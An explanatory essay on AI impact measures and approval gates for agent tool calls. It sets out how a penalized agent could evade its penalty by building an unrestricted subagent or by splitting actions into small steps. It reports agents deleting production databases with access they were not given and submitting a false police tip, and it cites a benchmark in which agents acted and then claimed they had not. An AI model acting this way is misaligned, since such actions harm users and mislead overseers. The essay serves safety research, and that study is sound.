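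Krakovna argued more generally that a measure with no information about human preferences can fail to tell a treasured bucket from a worthless one and give the same penalty for kicking either. She added that if AUP gets that information through its auxiliary goals, Turner and Armstrong should have nothing to disagree about.

Two other commenters under Armstrong's post tried to separate the cases without asking what people want. One, michaelcohen, suggested using the cost of replacement. If an expensive salt mixture is useful for many goals, spilling it lowers the attainable utility of each by roughly the cost of making more, so AUP should penalize spilling it more than spilling tap water. Donald Hobson suggested using later consequences. In his example, the water will go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are slightly wrong. One of his rules forbids actions that the robot knows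 will affect large amounts of energy. Like a penalty on foreseeable impact, this rule allows accidental effects on the weather but not a deliberate hurricane.

These proposals handle the factory and the reactor well, but not the bathwater. The bathwater has no practical use, and replacing it with pool water would release no energy, so people might never notice. Armstrong replied to Hobson that physical similarity doesn't match what people accept as similar enough. Someone who needs any liquid at all might be happy with purple-tinted alcohol, but no other water can replace the husband's bathwater.

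Turner (2019) thinks an impact measure has a different job. *Deducing Impact* separates *value impact*, which matters only to agents with particular goals, from *objective impact*, which matters to agents in general. A traffic jam, for example, matters a great deal to commuters who are late and hardly at all to anyone else. Turner also imagines robots on another planet that care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian blocks, the robots would lose everything they valued, but people on Earth wouldn't mind. An asteroid hitting the Earth would be a disaster for the people there and also for any visiting pebble collector, which couldn't collect pebbles if it were killed.

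In these terms, spilling the bathwater has a value impact but almost no objective impact. The owner can still stop or redirect the robot, just as people who lose to a Go program can switch it off, so the example counts little against Turner's aim of preserving people's power to get what they want. But it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a general penalty will also keep a household robot from causing harms like this one.

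Even for catastrophes, the distinction depends on which agents are considered. A gas that kills everything with lungs would be about as bad for people as an asteroid, but AUP could miss it, like the vase on the other side of the planet, if it barely changed the AI's own options. Preventing certain large harms, as well as small ones, therefore seems to require some information about human needs.

### Harmless waste and welcome side effects

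Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for its production rate. Its impact penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't operating. The AI can choose among several reactions, some of which produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others toxic waste.

Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, worth a task utility of 1. The first releases 5 tonnes of oxygen and the second releases 2 tonnes of poison. With R measured in tonnes, U is 1 − 5μ for the first and 1 − 2μ for the second. The AI chooses the poisonous reaction at every positive μ up to 0.5 and shuts the plant down above that, so no penalty weight makes it choose the harmless one. If only toxic waste counted, R would be 0 for the first reaction and 2 for the second, and the AI would choose the first at any positive μ. But the designer, or the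 AI, would have to know which substances hurt people.

Lindner and colleagues would want the AI to capture carbon dioxide if it found a way to do so at no cost while it worked, but a penalty on all change would count the captured gas as a deviation. They note that a measure based on several value functions could separate good effects from bad ones. The designer would still have to choose functions that give sensible values in every situation, which Lindner and colleagues considered an open problem in 2021.

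Turner's 2018 list of requirements kept human values out of the measure for a good reason. Designers most need an impact penalty when their attempt to teach an AI human values has failed, and a penalty that relies on the same learned values may fail in the same situations. This is a reason to keep the information in the penalty simple and to obtain it separately from the task reward. It isn't a sufficient reason to leave out all information about people, because the AI in the chemical plant needs information about what is toxic.

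Krakovna told AXRP that she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example and that she doesn't consider value neutrality very important. Like Shah, she doubts that a useful measure can be wholly value-neutral. Designers can include preferences by choosing what goes into the AI's description of the world, or by giving some future options more weight than others. She acknowledged the objection that if the AI has to learn human preferences anyway, designers might as well teach it all of them and drop the penalty. She tentatively answered that a separate term for low impact could make the AI's objective easier for people to inspect.

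A stronger answer is that the penalty needs much less information about human preferences. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* gives the example of telling an agent not to smash vases needlessly but to ignore convection currents. People with very different politics and moral views can agree on that. In the discussion of the bucket, Armstrong and Krakovna also concluded that a low-impact agent needs to know some human preferences, but far fewer than an agent that has to decide what a good world would be.

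An agent may be able to learn some of this without asking anybody. Lindner and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Rohin Shah and others that infers what people care about from how they have left their surroundings. If someone has kept a covered bucket in the same place for a year, the water probably matters to them. An open bucket beside a pool suggests that the water doesn't matter, although an agent would sometimes guess wrong about private attachments like the one to the bathwater.

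### Learning what is important or defining what is big

The comments under Arbital's article on low impact discuss whether designers need to define impact at all. One commenter proposes an agent that predicts which changes a person would call problematic if asked, and avoids making them. The agent learns to make these predictions from examples of human judgments, so the designers don't have to list the forbidden changes.

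The commenter argues that an agent can fall back on a simpler idea, "big change", if "important change" is too complicated to learn, as it may be. Suppose 1% of big changes are important. An agent that can recognize big changes but can't tell which ones matter should do at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. If it learns anything more, such as that poison matters and oxygen doesn't, its predictions improve. So a good learner should do no worse than an agent that designers have taught to measure size and told to treat every large effect with caution. The commenter adds that learning has a better record than handwritten definitions and is easier to fit into existing AI systems.

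The article's author has two main objections. The first is that people don't have enough time to check everything. In the author's example, ten people can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in all. If the agent ranks the catastrophic change 1,000th on its list of concerns, nobody will look at it that day. Suppose, as in the 1% example, that a plan involves 5,000 big changes, of which 50 are important, and the agent can't tell them apart. On average, a day's checks would find only four or five of the 50. Waiting for people to check every change would delay each plan of this size by more than eleven days.

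This objection also applies to a measure designers define by hand, if it marks the same 5,000 changes as big. The objection is a reason to prefer a hand-made measure only if its list is shorter or better ordered.

The second objection is that an agent might learn a rule that matches people's judgments on every training example but goes wrong when more capable versions of the agent think of stranger plans. The author compares this to a neural network that misreads a carefully chosen pattern of static. If designers understood exactly what the agent counted as low impact, they would have more reason to trust it after its options expanded. The commenter acknowledges this concern and agrees that people should study what kind of impact measure an agent would learn. So the two may disagree less about the finished agent than about whether anyone can safely build it without a definition of impact.

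Later practice has moved towards learning. In Overman and Bayati's experiments, language models scored actions for harm and autonomy using learned judgments, so nobody had to define either idea mathematically. But the experiments used text adventure games, which give an agent a short list of actions, so the results provide little evidence about plans unlike anything in the training examples. The 1% argument shows only that a good learner should predict at least as well *on average* as a simple rule. An agent searching for plans could still find the unusual cases where the learner's predictions are worst.

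### When people want a large effect

An agent that judges impact only by size treats preventing a disaster the same as causing one. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and an AI could lower that to 1%. The probability would change by 0.98. It would change by the same amount if the AI steered a harmless asteroid towards the Earth and raised the chance of a collision from 1% to 99%. With μ at 10 and a task utility of at most 1, the agent would do neither.

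When a commenter raised natural disasters in the 2018 discussion of AUP, Turner answered that stopping one was not a job for a low-impact agent. He thought such an agent might give technical advice, perhaps on how to design another AI that could stop the disaster. But he recognized that acting on the advice would not automatically be low impact. If the agent can foresee that its advice will save the Earth, it has the same reason to withhold the advice as to leave the asteroid alone.

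Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to permit one large effect while continuing to penalize the rest. They argue that this is easier than listing harms, because people usually have a much clearer idea of the good result they want than of everything that could go wrong. Their first proposal is to exempt the AI's message, O, from the penalty. If the AI stays off, another system sends a random message, so that every possible O has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty becomes

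**R = max |P(V|X, O) − P(V|¬X, O)|**

X still means that the AI was turned on, and V is still a complete set of readings. The formula now compares a world where the AI sent O with a world where the same message appeared by chance. If O contains the right coordinates for a laser that can deflect the asteroid, people aim the laser correctly in both worlds, so the rescue adds nothing to R. If the AI also takes over a factory, that happens only in the world where the AI is on, so R rises.

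The weakness is that the harmful effects of the message cancel out too. If O contains plans for a machine that destroys the power grid, people who trust the plans will build the machine whichever system sent them, so R stays low even though the grid fails. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the method makes the AI's other routes of influence safer but leaves the message itself as dangerous as before.

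### A stock pick that could have been lucky

If the only alternative is random noise, a sensible message is strong evidence that the AI is on, so without the exemption the AI would receive a penalty for saying anything intelligible. If the designers replaced the noise with a person or chatbot that also sends sensible messages, the AI would minimize its impact by imitating that source perfectly, which would make it useless as an adviser.

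Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting success instead of the message. In their example, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI is off, a random process picks one. If the chosen stock goes on to outperform all the others, the owners make an announcement, A. A random pick leads to the announcement one time in 1,000. The penalty compares only worlds where the announcement takes place:

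**R = max |P(V|X, A) − P(V|¬X, A)|**

Suppose the AI can pick the best stock 60% of the time. Its advice then makes the announcement 600 times as likely, but this doesn't add to the penalty because the formula takes success as given in both worlds. If the AI made its stock win by ruining the other 999 companies, the result would be very different from an ordinary lucky pick, so the penalty would be large. Armstrong and Levinstein call this arrangement a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway. The arrangement also limits the AI to one name out of 1,000, which leaves very little room for a dangerous message.

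The announcement would be a bad goal, because an AI told to bring it about could fake it. It is safer as a condition for comparing worlds, because in a world without the AI nobody is trying to fake success, so the announcement is good evidence that the pick won.

That reasoning works only if luck can plausibly produce the success, so Armstrong and Levinstein want A not to be too improbable without the AI. Suppose the owners will announce that a message contained a cure for cancer. Random text almost never contains one, so in nearly all the worlds where the announcement happens without the AI, somebody has made a mistake or committed fraud. The penalty would then push the AI towards making its own world resemble one with a false cure.

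The formula also leaves out worlds without an announcement, so in the 40% of cases where the AI picks the wrong stock, this R would not count any other damage the AI did. A designer could add a second comparison for those cases, between worlds where the AI's pick failed and worlds where a random pick failed. The AI would then have a reason to keep its other effects small whether or not its advice worked.

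### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job of deflecting the asteroid between two AIs. One supplies the horizontal coordinate, x, for the laser, and the other the vertical coordinate, y. Each AI is switched on by a separate signal that has a tiny chance of failing. The designers make each AI care only about worlds where the other is off, even though it may be almost certain that the other is on.

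In a made-up version of this example, each coordinate has 1,000 possible values, only one pair will deflect the asteroid, and a random number replaces the output of any AI that is switched off. Let R be the change in the chance of deflection, and set μ to 10. If a single AI supplied both coordinates, it would raise that chance from one in a million to nearly 1. Its penalty would be about 10, far more than the task is worth.

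The AI that supplies x evaluates its actions only in worlds where y is random. In those worlds, giving the right x raises the chance of deflection only from one in a million to one in 1,000, so the penalty is about 0.01. If the AI earns 1 point for giving the right x, it will do so. The other AI supplies y for the same reason. In reality both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser receives the correct coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

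The penalty still prevents each AI from doing large harm by itself. If the AI that supplies x escaped onto the internet and took over the world's factories, that would be a large impact even with the other AI off. But the arrangement doesn't penalize damage that requires both AIs, since each one ignores the worlds where that damage could happen. The AIs gain nothing by causing such damage, but the penalty wouldn't stop them from causing it by accident.

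The scheme also depends on keeping the AIs apart. If they were robots that met beside the laser, each would see the other moving but have to act as though it were switched off. A robot might decide that its camera is broken, or that someone has staged an elaborate trick, and then act on that belief. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to invent such complicated explanations and think their behaviour would become undefined. The method therefore suits two sealed programs that each output a number, but not robots that have to aim the laser themselves.

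Armstrong and Levinstein consider extending the idea to such robots by having each AI first work out general rules for low impact on the assumption that the other is off. The rules might include not taking over the world and not filling the universe with self-replicating probes. Each AI could then write its rules into a subagent, which would act in the real world and know that the other AI was on.

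The subagent might apply the rules too broadly and decide that low impact means withholding the correct coordinate, because supplying it now helps to move an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the deflection in the same way as the winning stock, since a successful deflection is a clear outcome. They have no such remedy for a second problem, illustrated by the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts." This rule counts as low impact in every world the first AI used to work out its rules, but the subagent then applies it in a world where the other AI is on.

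A person can see that the rule is artificial, but it is hard to say why. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with the word "grue", which describes things that are green if people examine them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions, even though they imply different colors for emeralds examined later. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to make an AI prefer the natural concept. An agent that learns "important change" from human judgments has the same problem when it encounters a kind of change that its examples didn't cover.

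## A robot that builds a helper and large effects reached by small steps

Even if an impact measure correctly estimates the size of each action, an agent might still cause a large change through a series of small ones, or pass the work to another agent whose actions the penalty doesn't cover.

### Cutting one action into many

Suppose a designer forbids any action with an impact above 2. An agent can still make a change of size 10 by taking ten permitted steps of size 1. If the limit of 2 applies to the running total instead, the agent has to stop after the second step.

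Turner argued in 2018 that AUP gives this second kind of protection, however finely an agent divides its actions. His penalty for the fourth step of a plan compares the future in which the agent stops after step 3 with the future in which it stops after step 4. In both, the agent then does nothing until the plan would have ended. The second future becomes the baseline for step 5, so each comparison starts where the previous one ended.

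The rest follows from the triangle inequality, under which a route through intermediate points is never shorter than the straight line. If a plan lowers the agent's attainable utility for cleaning from 10 to 4, the changes along the way add up to at least 6, however many steps the plan has. They add up to more if the utility reverses direction, as when it falls to 2 and then recovers to 4, for a total of 10. Finer steps can therefore raise the penalty but never lower it. The unit of impact stays the same, because making the reference paperclip is still a single action.

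This argument requires the same unit at every step, but the 2019 formula's unit grows as the agent gains power, because the formula divides each change by what the agent could currently attain after doing nothing. Suppose an agent makes itself a hundred times better at every auxiliary goal. If it does so in one action, R is 99. If it improves by 10% at a time, R is 0.1 for each step, and the roughly 48 steps add up to only about 4.8. The 2018 version avoids this problem because its unit is the smallest reading so far, which an agent can't enlarge by gaining power.

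### A subagent that teleports

AUP measures what the agent itself could attain, so it can miss the power of a subagent that the agent builds without becoming more powerful itself. Stuart Armstrong illustrated this in a 2020 post, *Appendix*, with a robot in a long corridor.

The robot earns its reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of the corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. Teleporting represents becoming very powerful. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which is to reach a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to.

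The robot starts two moves from a glowing square, so it could reach the red button in three. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility for that goal is 0.9³, or 0.729. A move towards the glowing square would raise this to 0.81, and a move away would lower it to 0.656. Either would incur a penalty. If μ is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square. The penalty works, because the robot never learns to teleport.

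Now suppose the robot can assemble a subagent from parts beside it. The robot stays two moves from a glowing square while it builds, so its attainable utility remains 0.729 and R is 0. The finished subagent steps onto the glowing square, teleports to the blue button and collects the reward, while the first robot does nothing more. In a long corridor, building the subagent is quicker than walking to the button.

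The trick works only if the robot gives up some control. Armstrong explains in the longer *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an obedient subagent would count among the robot's own abilities. If the robot could reach its auxiliary goal by shouting an order, its attainable utility would rise, and so would R. The robot therefore fixes the subagent's program before attaching its legs, so it never has a working subagent it could redirect.

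The program can also exploit how AUP measures attainable utility. AUP calculates the Q-value for an auxiliary goal as if the robot will pursue that goal from now on, which it never does. The robot can therefore tell the subagent to pursue the task unless the robot starts pursuing an auxiliary goal. If the robot does, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the robot's attainable utility where it would have been without a subagent.

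In the earlier workshop example, taking control of every other robot gave the robot an R of 0.8 and a U of −0.6. If a subagent took control instead and kept the first robot's attainable utilities at 10 for cleaning, stacking and delivering, R would be 0 and the first robot would have the full task utility of 1.

### Which penalties fail

How much a subagent can get away with depends on the baseline and on what the penalty limits. These are Armstrong's conclusions, with stepwise inaction looking only one step ahead:

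| What the penalty limits | Stepwise inaction | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| changes in the world, as in coarse-graining | fails | holds |
| the agent's loss of abilities, as in relative reachability | fails | holds |
| the agent's gain in abilities, as in AUP | fails | mostly fails |

With stepwise inaction, the robot only has to avoid a penalty during the building stage, perhaps by programming the subagent to stay still for its first two turns. After that, the robot always chooses the null action, which is also its baseline, so R is 0 whatever the subagent does.

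Inaction rollouts partly close this gap. They forecast what happens if the robot does nothing. Since the robot does in fact do nothing, the subagent can't behave well in the forecast and badly in reality. According to Armstrong, the penalty then works much as it would if the baseline were inaction from the start.

With that baseline, a penalty on changes in the world counts a change the subagent makes as if the robot had made it. A limit on lost abilities also still works. If the robot has to give the subagent its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the red button, and R rises. The robot can avoid this by building a subagent that would go to the red button on request, because it then keeps the ability.

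A limit on gained abilities mostly fails, though it still constrains the subagent somewhat. If the subagent's route crosses the red button, the robot's attainable utility rises as the subagent approaches, because the robot only has to wait for the subagent to press it. The limit therefore allows the subagent to gain the power to press the button but not to use it. Armstrong considers this much worse for AUP than for relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit power.

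Naiff and Goel think this loophole also affects relative reachability, though indirectly. A very powerful agent has so many options that it can make drastic changes and still keep most states within reach. They add that an agent doesn't have to build anything to use the loophole, since it could persuade a person to do the work.

To include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, the agent would first have to recognize what counts as a subagent. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty by replacing the subagent with a boulder that rolls past the red button and on to the blue one. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had "decided" to turn, because physics fixes its path, but the subagent's program fixes the subagent's path just as firmly.

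Armstrong's hand-built examples use a single auxiliary goal. With 30 goals, the subagent would have to keep 30 attainable utilities steady and compensate for the parts used to build it. He accepts that this adds many constraints, but a capable agent would have far more ways to satisfy them than a robot on a grid. The agent also doesn't need to reduce R to 0. Most useful plans incur some penalty, so it will build a subagent whenever that is the lowest-penalty way to do the task. The argument is therefore a serious objection to using AUP on very capable agents, but it gives little reason to expect agents like those trained in SafeLife to build such subagents.

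### Turner's repair

In 2018, Turner argued that creating a powerful successor would have about as much impact as becoming one. After reading *Appendix*, he called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He still thought the gap came from a design choice that someone could fix without teaching the agent human values.

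Turner's own attempt, later in 2020, replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's task. An agent usually seeks power because power helps with its task, so Turner proposed penalizing any increase in the agent's future ability to do that task. A subagent that kept this ability low would also have to limit progress on the task, which would defeat the purpose of building the subagent.

Armstrong found a way round this too, using a problem another commenter had raised. Suppose a subagent takes ten turns to build. The robot programs it to wait one turn if it is finished on time, but to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. At every stage of building, the robot can carry on or pause for a turn, and either way the subagent starts work on turn 12. The robot's prospects are the same in both cases, so R is 0 at each of the ten steps, even though the steps together produce a subagent with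 no restrictions. The triangle inequality doesn't help because the chain of comparisons is broken. The baseline at each step is a one-turn pause, after which the robot can still finish the subagent, so the baseline never includes a world where the robot gives up.

Turner agreed that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, which also let Armstrong's other robot lower its penalty by blocking its own path. He doubted that this made the problem insoluble, since people had wrongly concluded before that AUP could not work.

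Krakovna objected to the repair for a different reason. She imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic wouldn't make the AI better at designing viruses, so it would incur no penalty. But reading a biology textbook would be penalized, because it would make the AI better at its task. She also expected such an agent either to do nothing or to pursue its task without restraint, depending on μ, because the penalty directly opposes the task.

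Turner compared his idea to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to better steel. Turner thought these were good questions. He still felt the idea behind the proposal was sound, but he conceded that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped.

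A commenter under *Subagents and impact measures* considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the agent would be penalized for high attainable utility regardless of its cause. The commenter rejected this because it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, since the formula can't distinguish a helpful person from a subagent.

The most reliable option in Armstrong's table measures changes in the world against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. But that baseline again gives the agent an incentive to offset its effects in harmful ways, so neither baseline avoids both problems.

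Nayebi (2026) approaches subagents through corrigibility. One requirement is that anything the agent builds must also accept shutdown. A theorem extends the safety guarantee to agents that create other agents over many steps, and it still bounds the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned its objectives slightly wrong and plans slightly badly.

Most of this protection comes from objectives ranked above low impact. In the single-step version, the agent's highest priority is to wait for approval from a person, who could refuse to let it build a subagent. The low-impact objective would be a weak defence by itself, because it uses a stepwise inaction baseline and looks only one step ahead. The agent could get around it by building a subagent programmed to stay still for two turns, unless one of the auxiliary goals happened to depend on whether the subagent existed.

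### Two buyers and five thousand breakfasts

Several agents can also have a large combined effect without any of them intending to evade anything. Arbital describes a case, which it credits to Armstrong, of two AIs that share a task. If either one stops, the other does all the work.

Suppose two AIs are buying up a region's wire, and this raises the chance of a shortage from 0 to 0.9. Each AI compares the world where it buys wire with the world where it does nothing. If it did nothing, the other AI would buy all the wire, so the chance of a shortage is 0.9 in both worlds, and each AI calculates an R of 0. A single AI could create this situation by building its own backup before it starts the task.

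Armstrong and Levinstein warn more generally that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, as in their plan for the asteroid laser. Each wire buyer would then consider only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds, a shortage occurs only if it buys the wire, so R is 0.9. With μ at 10, the penalty is 9 and neither AI goes ahead.

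This remedy depends on how the agents' effects combine. The table adds two cases, the laser and a fleet of 5,000 breakfast robots that each serve apricots to a different voter. As before, each serving raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.00004.

| Agents | R for each, if the others are on | R for each, if the others are off | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| two wire buyers | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
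| two AIs aiming a laser | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 1 |
| 5,000 breakfast robots | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | about 0.2 |

Indifference reveals the effect of the wire buyers, because either could cause the shortage alone, but it hides the effect of the laser, which needs both AIs. Hiding the laser's effect was useful for deflecting an asteroid, but indifference would also hide a disaster that needed both AIs. A designer who wanted to catch both kinds of effect could penalize each AI by the larger of its two figures.

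Neither figure shows the effect of the breakfast robots, because each robot's penalty is too small to change what it serves. If one AI shifted the election by 0.2 and μ were 10, its penalty would be 2, which is more than any task is worth. Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch for a particular problem and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain.

The breakfast robots need a limit on their combined impact for the same reason a single agent needs a limit on its running total. If the whole fleet may shift the election by no more than 0.1, each robot's share is 0.00002. Serving apricots would use twice that, so the robots would have to serve biscuits. But the designer has to know how many robots are running. If several companies sell them, the companies would have to share one limit.

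## Language-model agents and which tool calls should wait for approval

A shared limit on impact requires an estimate of R for every action, but the language-model agents now doing office work rarely calculate one. They act through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to edit a file, query a database or send a message. Instead, designers decide which calls an agent can make on its own and which have to wait for a person's approval.

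### A false tip and a lost database

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter discarded the tip as spam before it reached detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

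Filling in a web form is routine, and this one had little effect, but the model had no reason to count on a spam filter to block it. If a false tip has, say, a 20% chance of sending a detective after the wrong person, its foreseeable impact is 0.2 even if a filter catches it. A penalty based on the agent's own future options would be close to zero, because misleading the police would hardly affect what the model could do next. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, called the impact of such incidents minimal. The company still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a much blunter rule than an impact penalty.

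An agent did more damage in April 2026 at a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus, that found an access key in the company's code during a routine task. It used the key to reach the production database, which holds the live data, and deleted both the database and the backups. If it had deleted only the database, the company could have restored it from the backups. Smith and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, both report that the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody can step in that quickly, so a safeguard would have had to work before the command ran.

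The harm a command can do depends on where it runs. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test version and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups saved only part of the data. The task an agent is given is also a poor guide to the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

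One safeguard is written guidance for the model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) separates misunderstandings from mistakes in execution. Because a model may misunderstand its task or be misled by hidden instructions on a website, the spec tells it to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. For mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood, the advice includes controlling side effects and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". An agent that asked about every detail would be useless, so this guidance depends on the model's judgment about when to stop.

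### Holding back without an outside rule

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in one detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two conflicting records, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act can't score above 25%.

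The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. If the two skills were unrelated, a model with these averages would get about 48% of pairs right. The actual average was 45.7%, so being good at tasks did not make a model better at holding back. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but progress was uneven among those tested. Later Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

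About half the pairs required a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest only required information. The models held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that did not, whereas an agent that was careful about side effects would hold back more reliably on the tasks that involved a change. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it went ahead and then claimed that it hadn't.

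Training can teach a model to ask before acting, but it may not do so with new tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a simulated office in which every tool has one of four types. A *pure* tool only calculates, a *read* tool looks something up, a *write* tool makes a change that the agent can correct later, and a *destructive* tool deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Agents have to propose a destructive call and wait for the user to confirm it. Before training, the base model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in one set of tests. Training taught small models to ask in the simulated office, but they asked much less reliably in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, apparently because they had learned to associate asking with the tools' names. Including the types in the tools' descriptions helped only a little. This is a good reason to enforce the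 confirmation rule in software outside the model.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose such a rule in *Can You Undo It?*. They sort tool calls into five classes by what it would take to undo them, assuming the calls work as intended. The examples in this table come from their experiments with Git, which stores successive versions of files, and the database program SQLite.

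| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | act | read from a database |
| R1, restorable | writing back the exact earlier state | act, then notify | save a new version in Git |
| R2, compensable | a known further step, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | ask, or use a pre-approved budget | create a database table |
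| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | clear the changes queued for saving in Git |
| R4, irreversible | impossible | never act alone | overwrite data in a database |

Exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or the person it acts for can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. In the PocketOS case, the first condition failed once the backups were gone. With the false tip, the third failed as soon as the police site received it, so a gate using these classes would have held the form for approval.

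Other researchers classify messages differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Small agents should know what their tools do* calls it destructive because the recipients have read it. Which classification is right depends largely on how soon the correction arrives and what people do before then. A correction sent within a minute might have made the Philadelphia tip harmless, but one sent after twelve weeks would have been too late if a detective had already acted on the tip. An agent can't be sure it will notice its mistake in time, so R4 is the safer default.

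Irreversible steps also cause trouble when the agent makes no mistake, because users change their minds. Zhai and colleagues show that if an irreversible step conflicts with a user's revised request, no planning method can fully meet that request. This follows almost directly from the definition of "irreversible", but it matters for the order in which an agent works. An agent organizing a conference, for example, should settle the date and venue before it sends the invitations, even if the user has approved every step.

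### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They placed 62.1% of the tools in R0, 21.5% in R4 and 16.4% in the three classes between them. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are in R4.

These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and six were lower. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 labelled R1 to R3, including one of the 31 labelled R1.

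The review oversampled the rarer classes, so the match rate of about 51% understates agreement across the whole registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives about 74%. The boundary between R1 and R2 matters more to an agent's owner because that is where the software starts asking for approval. The two sets of labels fall on different sides of that boundary for 38 of the 148 tools, and in 36 of those cases the reviewer's rating would add an approval request. There was only one reviewer, who was also an author, so this is weak evidence about which label is correct. The results suggest that people can easily identify harmless and irreversible calls but find it much harder to say which changes are safe to undo.

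The undo experiments help explain why. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both changes. The file then matched its original condition, but not what it would have contained if the agent had done nothing, which is the same flaw that the starting state baseline has. A merge that removed only the agent's edit gave the right result. When both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

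In another experiment, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its earlier state but destroyed the new row. Even a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had never acted would be a poor guide here, because without the agent there would have been no table to add the row to. The cure for cancer raises the same problem on a larger scale, since undoing the agent's work also destroys what people have built on it. A guard that blocked the agent from deleting the table after someone had changed it kept the row safe.

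### What asking costs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often agents would have to ask for approval by applying several rules to recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The agent made 8,761 tool calls in 1,209 ordinary runs. Another 949 runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and in 29 of these the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular call.

| Rule | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Attack calls held for approval, out of 29 |
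|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask for every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with copies saved beforehand | 1,903 | 29 |

The *session guard* is an extra rule to prevent leaks. Once an agent has read data, any call that could send data outside counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because the address can carry stolen information. If the rule treats web page fetches as ordinary reads, it misses all 11 additional attack calls in the third row and holds only 18, the same number as asking for approval before every write.

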